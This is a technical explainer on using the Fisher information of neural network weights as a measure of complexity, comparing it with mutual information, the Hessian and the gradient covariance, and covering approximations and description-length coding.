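# Fisher information of neural network weights as a measure of complexity

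## Two meanings of information and the question of generalisation

Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to a small change in its parameters. It is named after Ronald Fisher, the statistician who made it central to estimation theory in the 1920s. A neural network that labels images also has parameters, often millions of them, and its output for any image is a probability distribution over labels. One can therefore compute Fisher information for a trained network much as one would for a biased coin. Researchers use the result as a rough measure of the network's complexity, meaning how much it has stored in its weights.

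Most people know the word "information" from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, where it has a different meaning. Shannon's information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another, while Fisher's measures how sensitive a network's output distribution is to small changes in its weights. The two are related, closely under some conditions, but they have different units, and one can be large where the other is zero.

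### Classifiers, loss and the generalisation gap

A network that sorts small photographs into ten classes has d weights, the adjustable numbers that scale and shift the signals passing through it. Together they form a list w. For an image x, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network therefore defines a conditional distribution p_w(y|x), the probability of label y given image x when the weights are w.

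Training fits w to a training set D of N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by lowering the cross-entropy loss,

L_D(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The loss on an example is 0.1 nats if the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 nats if it gives it 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training examples and moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces that loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the length of each step depends on a setting called the learning rate.

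Nobody cares much about the training examples themselves, whose labels are already known. What matters is the loss on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training set, and in practice people estimate it by holding back a test set. Why networks with far more weights than examples often have small gaps "remains incompletely understood", according to Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*

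### Why counting weights fails

The obvious measure of complexity is d, the number of weights, and it works well in classical statistics. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) recall in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* that d/N is an unbiased estimate of the generalisation gap for a least-squares regression whose assumptions hold.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For this network, the formula predicts a gap of 33 nats per example. But the network classified every training image correctly and about 86% of new ones, so its mistakes would need an average loss of about 230 nats to produce that gap. The formula's assumptions don't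 hold for such a network, so its failure is unsurprising, but the size of the error is striking.

The paper's best-known experiment is a stronger objection to counting weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would get. The same architecture, with the same d, therefore had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones, a difference that no function of d alone can explain. The number of weights is also a poor way to rank architectures. A plain three-layer network with 1,735,178 weights, only 5% more than Inception, fitted the real training labels perfectly but classified just 52% of test images correctly.

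*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random labels rule out one possible explanation of generalisation, that SGD reaches only a small, simple subset of the many functions the architecture can express. If the reachable set were small, SGD would have failed to fit labels unrelated to the images, and its training error would have been high, like its error on new data. Instead, its training error was low.

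The parameter count can also understate complexity. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter (d = 1), but its capacity in the sense of classical learning theory is infinite, because suitable choices of α separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

A more useful measure would depend on the particular trained network and differ between the two copies of Inception. The information needed to memorise random labels gives it a natural scale. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that reproduces all of them must in effect record them one by one. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, put the complexity of a typical randomly labelled dataset at about N log K nats, where K is the number of classes. This is roughly 115,000 nats for CIFAR-10. They describe fitting such a dataset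 as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task, because there is nothing to learn.

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity of a trained model explains why it generalises. Classical theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a *class* of models to a small gap between training and test loss. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* model that training returns, for which, they argue, no such theorem exists. They add that how simple a single model looks depends on the language used to describe it. This is a serious objection to any use of Fisher information as a measure of complexity, because Fisher information also depends on the description, as the coin example below shows. The closest thing to a reply is the PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds test loss by training loss plus a term that grows with the divergence between two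 distributions over weights. But one of these is a reference distribution that must be chosen before training, so the bound still depends on a choice of language, though it makes that choice explicit.

### Three definitions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(p, q) is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If p is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and q is a fair coin, KL(p, q) is 0.37 nats and KL(q, p) is 0.51 nats. Because its value depends on the order of the two distributions, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

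Shannon's mutual information between the weights and the training set is an average of such divergences. Suppose someone draws a training set D at random and runs a training procedure on it. The procedure may involve chance, so write Q(w|D) for the distribution of the weights it returns, and Q(w) for the distribution one gets by averaging over all the training sets that might have come up. Then

I(w;D) = E_D [ KL( Q(w|D), Q(w) ) ].

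Suppose there are two equally likely training sets and a network with a single weight that is either 0 or 1. If training returns 0 for the first set and 1 for the second, the weight identifies the training set, and the mutual information I(w;D) is log 2 = 0.69 nats. If training is noisy and returns the matching value 90% of the time, I(w;D) falls to 0.37 nats. If the weight is set by a coin toss regardless of the data, I(w;D) is zero.

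The Fisher information matrix F needs no second training set. Take one training input xᵢ and one possible label y, and compute the gradient of log p_w(y|xᵢ) with respect to the weights, a list of d numbers that statisticians call the score. Multiply the score by itself as an outer product, which gives a d×d matrix. Average these matrices over the labels, using the network's own probabilities, and then over the inputs:

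F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p_w(y|xᵢ) ∇log p_w(y|xᵢ) ∇log p_w(y|xᵢ)ᵀ.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives this form, and *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) uses it. F is a per-example average throughout. The true labels yᵢ affect F only through their earlier effect on w. Replacing the model's own labels with the true ones gives a different matrix, the gradient covariance C. Many papers call C the "empirical Fisher", but Thomas and colleagues object to the name because C need not approach F even with unlimited data. Their simplest example is estimating the mean of a cloud of points under a model that assumes unit variance. There F is the identity matrix whatever the points are, while C at the best fit is the covariance of the points.

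For the small Inception network, F has about 2.7 trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. People instead compute its trace (the sum of its diagonal), estimate its determinant, or treat one layer at a time. Bernstein and colleagues computed the exact matrix separately for each layer of ResNet-20, a compact image classifier.

### How divergence and Fisher information connect

Nudge the weights from w to w + δ. How much does the network's output distribution change, measured in KL divergence? Expand the logarithm for one input:

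log p_{w+δ} ≈ log p_w + δᵀ∇log p_w + ½ δᵀ(∇²log p_w)δ.

The divergence is the average of log p_w − log p_{w+δ} under p_w. The first-order term drops out, because the average of ∇log p_w under p_w is Σ_y ∇p_w(y|x), the gradient of a sum that always equals one. What survives is the second-order term, and the average of −∇²log p_w under the model is exactly F. (This is also the link to the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.) Averaged over inputs,

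KL(p_w, p_{w+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Martens points out that swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence leaves the formula unchanged to second order, so KL is approximately symmetric for small steps. The literature is inconsistent about the factor of ½. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019), which did most to frame the comparison between Fisher's and Shannon's measures in network weights, writes δᵀFδ without the ½ and defines the loss as a sum over examples, where others take the mean. This report keeps the ½ and uses the mean loss.

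### A coin in two coordinates

A coin with heads probability p is the smallest possible model, with p as its only weight. The log-probability is log p for heads and log(1−p) for tails, so the scores are 1/p and −1/(1−p). Square them, weight each by how often it occurs, and add:

F = p·(1/p²) + (1−p)·(1/(1−p)²) = 1/(p(1−p)).

We can also describe the same coin by its log-odds, s = log(p/(1−p)), which is close to what a network's last layer produces before softmax. The scores become 1−p for heads and −p for tails, and the same sum gives F = p(1−p).

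| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| F in the coordinate p | 4 | 101 |
| F in log-odds | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Moving from a fair coin to a heavily biased one raises Fisher information 25-fold when it is measured in the probability p, and lowers it 25-fold when it is measured in the log-odds s. Vos (2026) works through this example in *Strong Likelihood Principle* and compares the choice of coordinate to the choice between inches and centimetres. The paper gives the conversion rule F(s) = F(p) × (dp/ds)², where dp/ds = p(1−p).

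Some combinations of these quantities do not change with the units. Vos takes 20 flips with 8 heads and computes the score at p = 0.5. The score is −8 in p and −2 in log-odds, and the Fisher information of all 20 flips is 80 in p and 5 in log-odds. Dividing the score by the square root of the Fisher information gives −0.89 in both coordinates. The KL divergence does not change either, because it depends only on the two distributions. Moving the coin from p = 0.5 to 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats. The approximation ½ δᵀFδ gives the same value to this precision in either coordinate, since the step is smaller where F is larger.

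That agreement holds only for small changes. When p moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the true divergence is 0.51 nats, while the quadratic formula gives 0.32 in the coordinate p and 0.60 in log-odds. Fisher information describes the divergence only close to a given point, and over longer distances the quadratic estimate depends on the choice of coordinate.

The coin example carries over to networks fairly directly. For a model with a yes/no output whose weights θ act only through the log-odds s, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on the limits of learning from human comparisons, derives the Fisher information of one observation as q(1−q)∇s∇sᵀ, where q is the probability of "yes". The factor q(1−q) is at most ¼ and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A network that has memorised its training set with great confidence has a tiny q(1−q) on every training example, so its F is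 small unless the gradients ∇s have grown enough to compensate. A low F therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has stored little information.

### Two different questions

The mutual information I(w;D) measures how much the weights reveal about which training set was drawn. It depends on the training procedure and the distribution of possible training sets, so it is not defined for a single trained network on its own. Any reversible recoding of the weights, such as a change of coordinates, leaves it unchanged.

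Fisher information F measures complexity only in the sense that it measures how precisely one must keep the weights of a particular network to prevent its outputs from drifting. If the tolerance is 0.001 nats, solving ½Fδ² = 0.001 gives an allowed error δ in p of about 0.022 for a fair coin, but only about 0.0045 for a coin with p = 0.99. Similarly, a network's weights need many decimal places in directions where F is large and hardly any where F is near zero.

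The mutual information I(w;D) and the Fisher information F can differ greatly. If a training procedure ignores its data and always returns the same weights, I(w;D) is zero, while F at those weights can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, suppose a network has a weight that affects no output, and the training procedure writes the first thousand training labels into that weight's decimal digits. I(w;D) then includes the information in all those labels, but F in the direction of that weight is zero. SGD does neither, and the argument for using one measure as a proxy for the other depends on how SGD behaves in practice, because the definitions alone don't guarantee that the two agree.

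The mutual information between the weights and the training set would be the natural measure to use, because bounds on the generalisation gap exist in terms of it. But computing it requires a distribution over training sets, and a practitioner has only one training set and one network. It can also be infinite when the final weights are a fixed function of the data. Achille and colleagues note in "Where Is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?" that Fisher information, unlike Shannon's measure, can be computed from a single dataset but does not directly inform generalisation. They therefore looked for conditions under which Fisher information would track Shannon mutual information.

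## How Fisher information relates to the curvature of the loss

F does not in general equal the curvature of the training loss, because the curvature depends on the true labels and the formula for F doesn't contain them. How close the two are depends on how well the network fits its training set and on which entries of the matrices one needs. Achille and colleagues, like most researchers who use Fisher information as a measure of complexity, treat F as a stand-in for this curvature. High curvature means that small errors in the trained weights raise the loss sharply, so it seems natural to take it as a sign that the weights store a lot of information.

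### Three matrices

All three matrices have d rows and d columns, and all three are averages over the training inputs.

| Matrix | What it averages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian, H | second derivatives of the loss | the true ones |
| Fisher information, F | outer products of gradients | drawn from the model |
| Gradient covariance, C | outer products of gradients | the true ones |

Averaging −∇²log p over the model's own labels also gives F, as the expansion of the KL divergence showed. F therefore differs from H, an average of second derivatives, and from C, an average of outer products of gradients, only in using the model's labels instead of the training labels. If the model's probabilities were the true ones and the training set were very large, all three would be nearly equal.

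Thomas and colleagues turn this into a bound on the squared distance between any two of the matrices, meaning the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This distance is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which adds up squared differences in probability, each divided by the model's probability. Because of that division, a single example to which the network gives a tiny probability can make the bound very large, even when the average loss is low.

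The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that writers close to statistics use it for F, because F uses the training inputs in place of the whole distribution of inputs. Most machine-learning papers use it for C.

### Why H and F approach each other

For one example with label y, let z be the K scores that the network produces before softmax. The cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σ exp(z_k). Its derivative with respect to z_k is the prediction error for class k, p_k − [k = y], where p_k is the softmax probability of class k and the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second derivatives form the K×K matrix S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which doesn't depend on y.

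Now let J be the K×d matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Applying the chain rule twice gives

∇²ℓ = JᵀSJ + Σ_k (p_k − [k = y]) ∇²z_k,

where ℓ is the loss on that example. The first term is the example's contribution to F. To see this, write e_y for the list with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of log p(y) is Jᵀ(e_y − p), and if y is a random draw from p, the covariance of e_y is exactly S. Averaging over the training set,

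H = F + (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_k (p_k(xᵢ) − [k = yᵢ]) ∇²z_k(xᵢ).

Optimisation researchers call the first term the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. It equals F for softmax with cross-entropy and for squared error, but not for every loss. Martens gives the example of a network that outputs both the mean and the log-variance of a Gaussian. That loss is not convex in the outputs, so the Gauss–Newton matrix is undefined, but F still exists.

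The usual argument for using F in place of H is that a well-fitted network has prediction errors close to zero, so the second term is small and H ≈ F. Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the difference that shrinks with the total prediction error. Achille and colleagues rely on the same argument, which requires writing the loss as a function of the scores, but they write it as a function of the probabilities. Read literally, their version fails because the derivative of −log p is −1/p, which goes to −1 instead of 0 on a perfectly fitted example.

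Even with the scores, it is weaker for classifiers than it looks. With squared error, the Gauss–Newton term JᵀJ stays put while the errors go to zero, so the approximation becomes as good as one likes. With cross-entropy, F goes to zero as well. Take a yes/no network with log-odds s that gives the right answer, "yes", a probability of 1 − ε. Its contribution to H is

ε(1−ε) ∇s∇sᵀ − ε ∇²s.

Both coefficients are about ε, so the difference between H and F vanishes as the fit improves. It need not shrink as a fraction of F, though, unless ∇s grows relative to ∇²s.

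### Is H equal to F in a ReLU network?

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) states that H and F are "exactly equal" for such networks when they are trained with softmax cross-entropy, and sets no condition on how well the network fits. It cites Martens, who did write that the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) makes the same claim, giving as its reason that the second derivative of a ReLU network with respect to its weights is zero almost everywhere.

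A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but not in its weights, because each layer multiplies the output of the previous layer by its own weights. In the smallest example, one hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight a and applies the ReLU, and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight b to give the log-odds s. When ax is positive, s = abx, and the mixed second derivative of s with respect to a and b is x, which is not zero. The decomposition that Martens uses has a curvature term for every activation function but omits the curvature that comes from multiplying weights by incoming signals.

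With x = 1 and true label "yes", the formula above gives these entries:

| a = b | Loss (nats) | Diagonal entries of F and of H | Off-diagonal entry of F | Off-diagonal entry of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.062 | 0.062 | −0.376 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.00111 | 0.00111 | 0.00099 |

In the badly fitted case, the off-diagonal entries of H and F differ in sign. H has a negative eigenvalue (−0.31), meaning the loss curves downwards in some direction. F cannot represent this because its eigenvalues are never negative. Between a = b = 2 and a = b = 3, the loss falls about 150-fold, but the discrepancy falls only from 25% of F's entry to 11%. This slow convergence is consistent with the argument about ε.

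The mismatch comes from a direction in which the output changes only at second order. If a and b both start at 2, and a rises by a small amount t while b falls by t, the product becomes 4 − t². The output doesn't change to first order, so F has an eigenvalue of zero in this direction. But the loss rises by about 0.018t², so H has positive curvature there. The determinant of F at this point is therefore zero, while that of H is 0.0022. Using the log-determinant of F in a formula that calls for H gives minus infinity instead of −6.1, unless one first adds a constant to the diagonal of F.

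The diagonal entries, however, agree in every row, and this holds in general. If all layers except one are fixed and no ReLU switches on or off, the scores are a linear function of that layer's weights, so their second derivatives with respect to those weights are zero. The residual term therefore drops out of that layer's own block of H, whatever the prediction errors are. *Beyond Folklore* (2019), a study of how to initialise ReLU networks, contains this argument. Botev, Ritter and Barber reach the same result in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) by computing the blocks recursively from the output layer backwards. Their recursions for H and for the Gauss–Newton matrix differ only by a term containing the second derivative of the activation function, which is zero for ReLU.

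Since the trace depends only on diagonal entries, Tr(H) = Tr(F) in these networks at any stage of training. Botev and colleagues conclude that the trace of H is never negative, so the loss surface of a ReLU network has no smooth peaks.

The claim of exact equality is therefore right about the blocks and the trace but wrong about the full matrix. Consistent with this, *Layer-wise Adaptive Step-Sizes for Stochastic First-Order Methods for Deep Learning* (2023) found only positive eigenvalues in each layer's block of H in a three-layer ReLU network, but some small negative ones in the full matrix. For a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between H and the Gauss–Newton matrix by the average of the prediction error times the size of the input, so the two are equal at zero loss. After the first hundred updates, the largest eigenvalues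 of the two matrices stayed close for most of training.

*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that piecewise-linear activations do not guarantee that the blocks agree when a network also normalises its signals or multiplies two of them together. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do both, so Tr(H) may not equal Tr(F) for them.

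Naganuma and colleagues' data are consistent with this. In their small networks the traces of H and F matched, but the estimates they computed from the inverse of each matrix did not agree perfectly. They attribute this to damping, the small multiple of the identity that they add before inverting. The off-diagonal blocks and the use of one random label per input to estimate F would also produce a mismatch. The error matters little in their larger experiments, which use only diagonals and traces of networks without normalisation layers.

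### Why C is not an estimate of F

More data need not bring C closer to F, as the mean-estimation example of Thomas and colleagues showed. A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 3, and the model is a Gaussian with its variance fixed at 1 and an adjustable mean w. The loss on a point x is ½(x − w)² plus a constant. Its second derivative is 1, so H = 1. Its gradient is w − x, which has a variance of 1 under the model, so F = 1 too. But in the data, at the best w, the gradient has a variance of 9, so C = 9 whether there are a hundred points or a billion. C differs from F because the model assumes the wrong variance.

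Kunstner and colleagues point out that C is not even a sampled version of F, despite its name. A sampled version would use labels drawn from the network's predictions, whereas C uses the training labels. They also argue against the common defence that C is a Gauss–Newton matrix. C fits that definition if one splits the computation at the probability p of the true label instead of at the scores. The first term of the chain rule is then ∇p∇pᵀ/p², which is the outer product of the gradient of log p. But the discarded term then has weight −1/p, whose size is always at least 1, so fitting the data better doesn't remove it.

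Martens illustrates the damage with the loss ½w², from a single data point at zero. Here F and H are both 1, and C is w². Natural gradient descent, a training method that divides the gradient by F, steps from w = 0.1 straight to the minimum. Dividing by C instead gives a step of 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is 100 times too long, and the overshoot grows as the starting point gets closer to the minimum.

If a yes/no classifier gives probability q to the true label of an example, that example contributes (1−q)²∇s∇sᵀ to C and q(1−q)∇s∇sᵀ to F, so the ratio of C to F is (1−q)/q. On an example fitted to q = 0.98, C is roughly fifty times smaller than F. On an example that the network gets confidently wrong, with q = 0.01, C is 99 times larger. Using C as an estimate of Fisher information may therefore give a value that is far too small on a memorised training set, or far too large on data with many confident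 errors.

C is used in place of F more often than it should be. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have re-implemented at least two well-known algorithms with C where the originals used F, and that several papers on the curvature of neural networks measured C instead. They still consider C useful. Training methods based on it work well, probably because they adapt to the noise in the gradients rather than to curvature. The noise also matters for generalisation, which is why the Takeuchi information criterion uses both H and C.

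### What the matrices look like in small networks

Thomas and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2020, though their experiments were small by current standards. They shrank the images from three standard datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) to 7×7 grey pixels so that the networks would be small enough to compute all three matrices exactly. The five architectures were logistic regression, networks with one and with two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks, one with batch normalisation. The one-hidden-layer network had 70 hidden units and about 4,200 weights. They varied the learning rate, batch size and number of training examples (from 5,000 to 50,000), trained for 750,000 steps, and recorded the matrices every 75,000 steps.

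They compared each pair of matrices by the ratio of their traces and by the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as one long vector. If both the ratio and the cosine are 1, the matrices are identical. At the start of training, H pointed in a different direction from F and C, but the cosines between all three soon became very high, far above those between random low-rank matrices. F and H had nearly the same trace, and C had a larger one.

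The agreement between the traces of F and H is less informative than it looks, because algebra guarantees it for ReLU networks without normalisation, and for logistic regression H and F are the same matrix. The cosine is more informative because it depends on the off-diagonal blocks. It indicates that the residual term becomes minor in these networks once training is under way. The experiment couldn't test whether the term stays minor in networks a thousand times larger.

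C is probably larger because of the ratio (1−q)/q, which lets a few badly predicted examples dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues also found that the distance between F and C remained large in some networks whose training loss was already low, which the χ² bound allows.

### Computing F for a larger network

The exact Hessian is too large to store for almost any network of practical interest, and so is F, which has the same number of entries. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that the exact Hessian of ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would take over 200 terabytes of memory, while the graphics processor they use for comparison has 80 gigabytes. For VGG-16, an older classifier with about 134 million weights, the Hessian would take about 70,000 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

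One rarely needs to write the matrix out, though. Martens describes how to multiply F by any vector v with roughly the compute of an ordinary training step. A forward pass computes Jv, the change in the scores when the weights move along v. Multiplying by S takes little compute because S is only K×K, and a backward pass then multiplies by Jᵀ. Many approximations go further and simplify F itself, each discarding different information.

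**Sampled labels.** The definition of F sums over all possible labels, so calculating it directly needs one backward pass per class for every input, or 100 per input for CIFAR-100. The standard shortcut draws one label at random from the network's predictions and uses its gradient. This estimate is right on average but noisy, especially for confident networks. If a yes/no network gives every true label a probability of 0.999, nearly all the Fisher information comes from the one draw in a thousand that lands on the wrong label. With 50,000 examples, that means about 50 useful draws and an error of around 14% in the trace. At a probability of 0.99999, there is on average half a useful draw in the whole training set, so the estimate will usually be almost zero. For memorised examples, it is safer to sum over the classes. Using the true labels avoids the sampling noise and needs no extra computation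 during training, but it gives C instead of F.

**Layer blocks.** This approximation keeps each layer's block of F and sets all entries that link different layers to zero. In a ReLU network this removes exactly the part in which F and H differ, so the block version of F is also the block version of H. It also removes any trade-off between layers, such as the direction in which a rises and b falls. In the two-weight example, the determinant goes from 0 to 0.005. Naganuma and colleagues justify the approximation by earlier work on very wide networks, where the blocks between layers are small compared with those on the diagonal. Even a single block can be too big to store. Botev and colleagues estimate several terabytes for a fully connected layer about a thousand units wide.

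K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) compresses each layer's block of the Fisher matrix. The gradient of the log-probability for one layer's weights is the outer product of u, the signals that enter the layer, and g, the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single example, the layer's block is the Kronecker product of uuᵀ and ggᵀ, which is the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second. The exact block averages these products over the examples, whereas K-FAC averages uuᵀ and ggᵀ separately and multiplies the averages. This ignores any tendency for large inputs and large derivatives to occur on the same examples. For instance, if a layer has one weight and there are two examples, one with u² = g² = 1 and one with u² = g² = 9, the exact value is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the large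 u is paired with the small g instead, the exact value is 9, but K-FAC still gives 25. K-FAC as first published also samples its labels. Botev and colleagues show how to avoid the sampling when the network has few outputs, but their method still uses the product of averages. Several experiments on memorised examples are based on K-FAC, so the same caveat applies to them.

**The diagonal.** The cheapest matrix approximation keeps one number per weight and treats every weight as independent of the rest. For a fully connected layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the savings look like this:

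| What one stores | Numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4 TB |
| Kronecker factors | 2,000,000 | 8 MB |
| Diagonal | 1,000,000 | 4 MB |

Keeping only the diagonal of F can make estimates of generalisation much worse. In a small two-layer network tested by Naganuma and colleagues, an estimate of the generalisation gap had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the true gap when it used the full F, and 0.52 when it used layer blocks. With the diagonal alone the correlation was −0.31, so larger estimates tended to go with smaller gaps. In a linear network with skip connections, all three versions did well.

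The trace of F can be estimated without any structural approximation by averaging vᵀFv over many random vectors v, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The off-diagonal entries of F cancel on average because v_i v_j is +1 as often as −1, while each diagonal entry is multiplied by 1. In the two-weight network at a = b = 2, vᵀFv is 0.283 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), and the average of the two is the trace, 0.141. This method, usually named after Michael Hutchinson, also works for H.

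Naganuma and colleagues timed most of these options on a single GPU, computing C along with the curvature matrix each time. For their two-layer network, with at most 720 weights, the exact calculation with H took 105 seconds. Replacing H with F cut this to 11 seconds, and using only the diagonals cut it to 3.7 seconds. For ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, the diagonals took 12.5 seconds, the traces alone took 10, and the random-vector estimate of Tr(H) took 91.

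The trace sums the eigenvalues over all directions, so one eigenvalue of 100 gives the same trace as a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The two networks take different amounts of storage, because in the first a single combination of weights needs high precision and the others need none, while in the second a hundred combinations each need moderate precision.

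## Fisher information as the cost of storing the weights

F shows how precisely each weight must be stored, so adding up the digits needed for all the weights gives a measure of complexity in nats. This idea long predates modern deep learning. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels do, and they worked out how much information it takes to send the weights to a receiver.

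### Sending the labels by sending a network

Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who has the training inputs and their labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the corrections the receiver needs to recover the true labels from the network's outputs. A simple network takes few bits to send but leaves many corrections. Hinton and van Camp follow the information theorist Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, under which the best network is the one that minimizes the total length of the two messages.

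For a classifier, the length of the corrections can be computed from the training loss. An optimal code uses −log p nats for an outcome to which both parties assign probability p, so the label yᵢ takes −log p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ) nats, and all the labels together take N times the training loss.

The weights are harder to encode, because a real number has infinitely many digits. One could round every weight to the same fine grid and code it with a Gaussian centred on zero. The number of bits for a weight is then a constant plus a multiple of its square, which reproduces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits", since it stores every weight to the same number of digits whether or not the network needs them.

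Their alternative is to send noisy weights. Before training, the sender and receiver agree on a reference distribution P for each weight. After training, the sender has a noise distribution Q around each trained value, and makes it wide if the weight hardly matters. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one value from Q, rounds it to a fine tolerance t, and sends it using a code based on P. This makes the message long. But once the receiver has recovered the labels, it can rerun the sender's training algorithm, arrive at the same Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried a useful message, so they don't count towards the network's description length.

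Suppose P and Q are both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the tolerance t is 0.0001. Sending the value takes 10.13 nats on average, of which 6.02 are recovered, leaving 4.11. Making t ten times smaller adds 2.30 nats to both the amount sent and the amount recovered, so the difference does not change. In general, the net code length is the average of log Q(w) − log P(w) under Q, which is KL(Q, P). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing this "bits-back" coding in 1990. They use it to interpret the cost function of a Bayesian training method as a code length.

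### The trade-off between loss and information

Achille and colleagues adopt the same quantity for networks of any depth. They choose Q to minimise

N · E_Q[L_D(w)] + β · KL(Q, P),

where E_Q is the average over the noisy weights. The information in the weights is KL(Q, P) at the minimum. The number β is an exchange rate: one accepts up to β nats of extra training loss to save one nat in the weights. With β = 1 the total is the length of the sender's message.

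Achille and colleagues call P the pre-distribution and Q the post-distribution to distinguish them from a Bayesian prior and posterior. Training returns a single set of weights, and Q is used to measure how precisely they must be stored. Q need not resemble the distribution of weights that SGD would produce over repeated runs.

Memorising a random label, chosen from K possibilities, removes about log K nats of loss and adds about log K nats of information to the weights, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 1. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, tested this by training a version of the AlexNet image classifier on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty on the information in its weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the network went sharply from fitting the labels to not fitting them, at about the penalty strength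 the theory predicted.

### The Gaussian calculation

Fisher information enters when both distributions are Gaussian. Let P have mean zero and standard deviation s in every direction, and let Q have its mean at the trained weights w and covariance Σ. The standard formula for two Gaussians gives

KL(Q, P) = ½ [ Tr(Σ)/s² + ‖w‖²/s² − d + d log s² − log det Σ ].

For small noise, one can expand the loss to second order around w. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise does, so

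N · E_Q[L_D] ≈ N · L_D(w) + (N/2) Tr(HΣ).

Wider noise raises the loss but reduces the KL divergence through −log det Σ. The best compromise is where the derivative of the total with respect to Σ is zero:

(N/2)H + (β/2)(I/s² − Σ⁻¹) = 0, which gives Σ = (N·H/β + I/s²)⁻¹.

Let hᵢ be the eigenvalues of H, the curvatures along its principal directions, and write cᵢ = s²N·hᵢ/β. The noise variance in direction i is s²/(1 + cᵢ). Where the curvature is zero, this equals the variance of P, so the direction costs nothing beyond its share of the norm term below. Where it is high, the variance is close to β/(N·hᵢ). Substituting Σ back into the KL divergence gives

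KL(Q, P) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + cᵢ) + ‖w‖²/(2s²) − ½ Σᵢ cᵢ/(1 + cᵢ).

The last sum comes from the trace of Σ and is never more than ½ per direction. The noise raises the loss by β times the same sum, so the two cancel in the trade-off, whose minimum is

N · L_D(w) + β [ ½ Σᵢ log(1 + cᵢ) + ‖w‖²/(2s²) ].

The first term in the brackets is half the log-determinant of I + s²N·H/β. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives the same expression with slightly different symbols.

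Achille and colleagues then replace H with F, so that one can compute the cost at any point in training. With H, the logarithm is undefined if any eigenvalue is below −β/(s²N).

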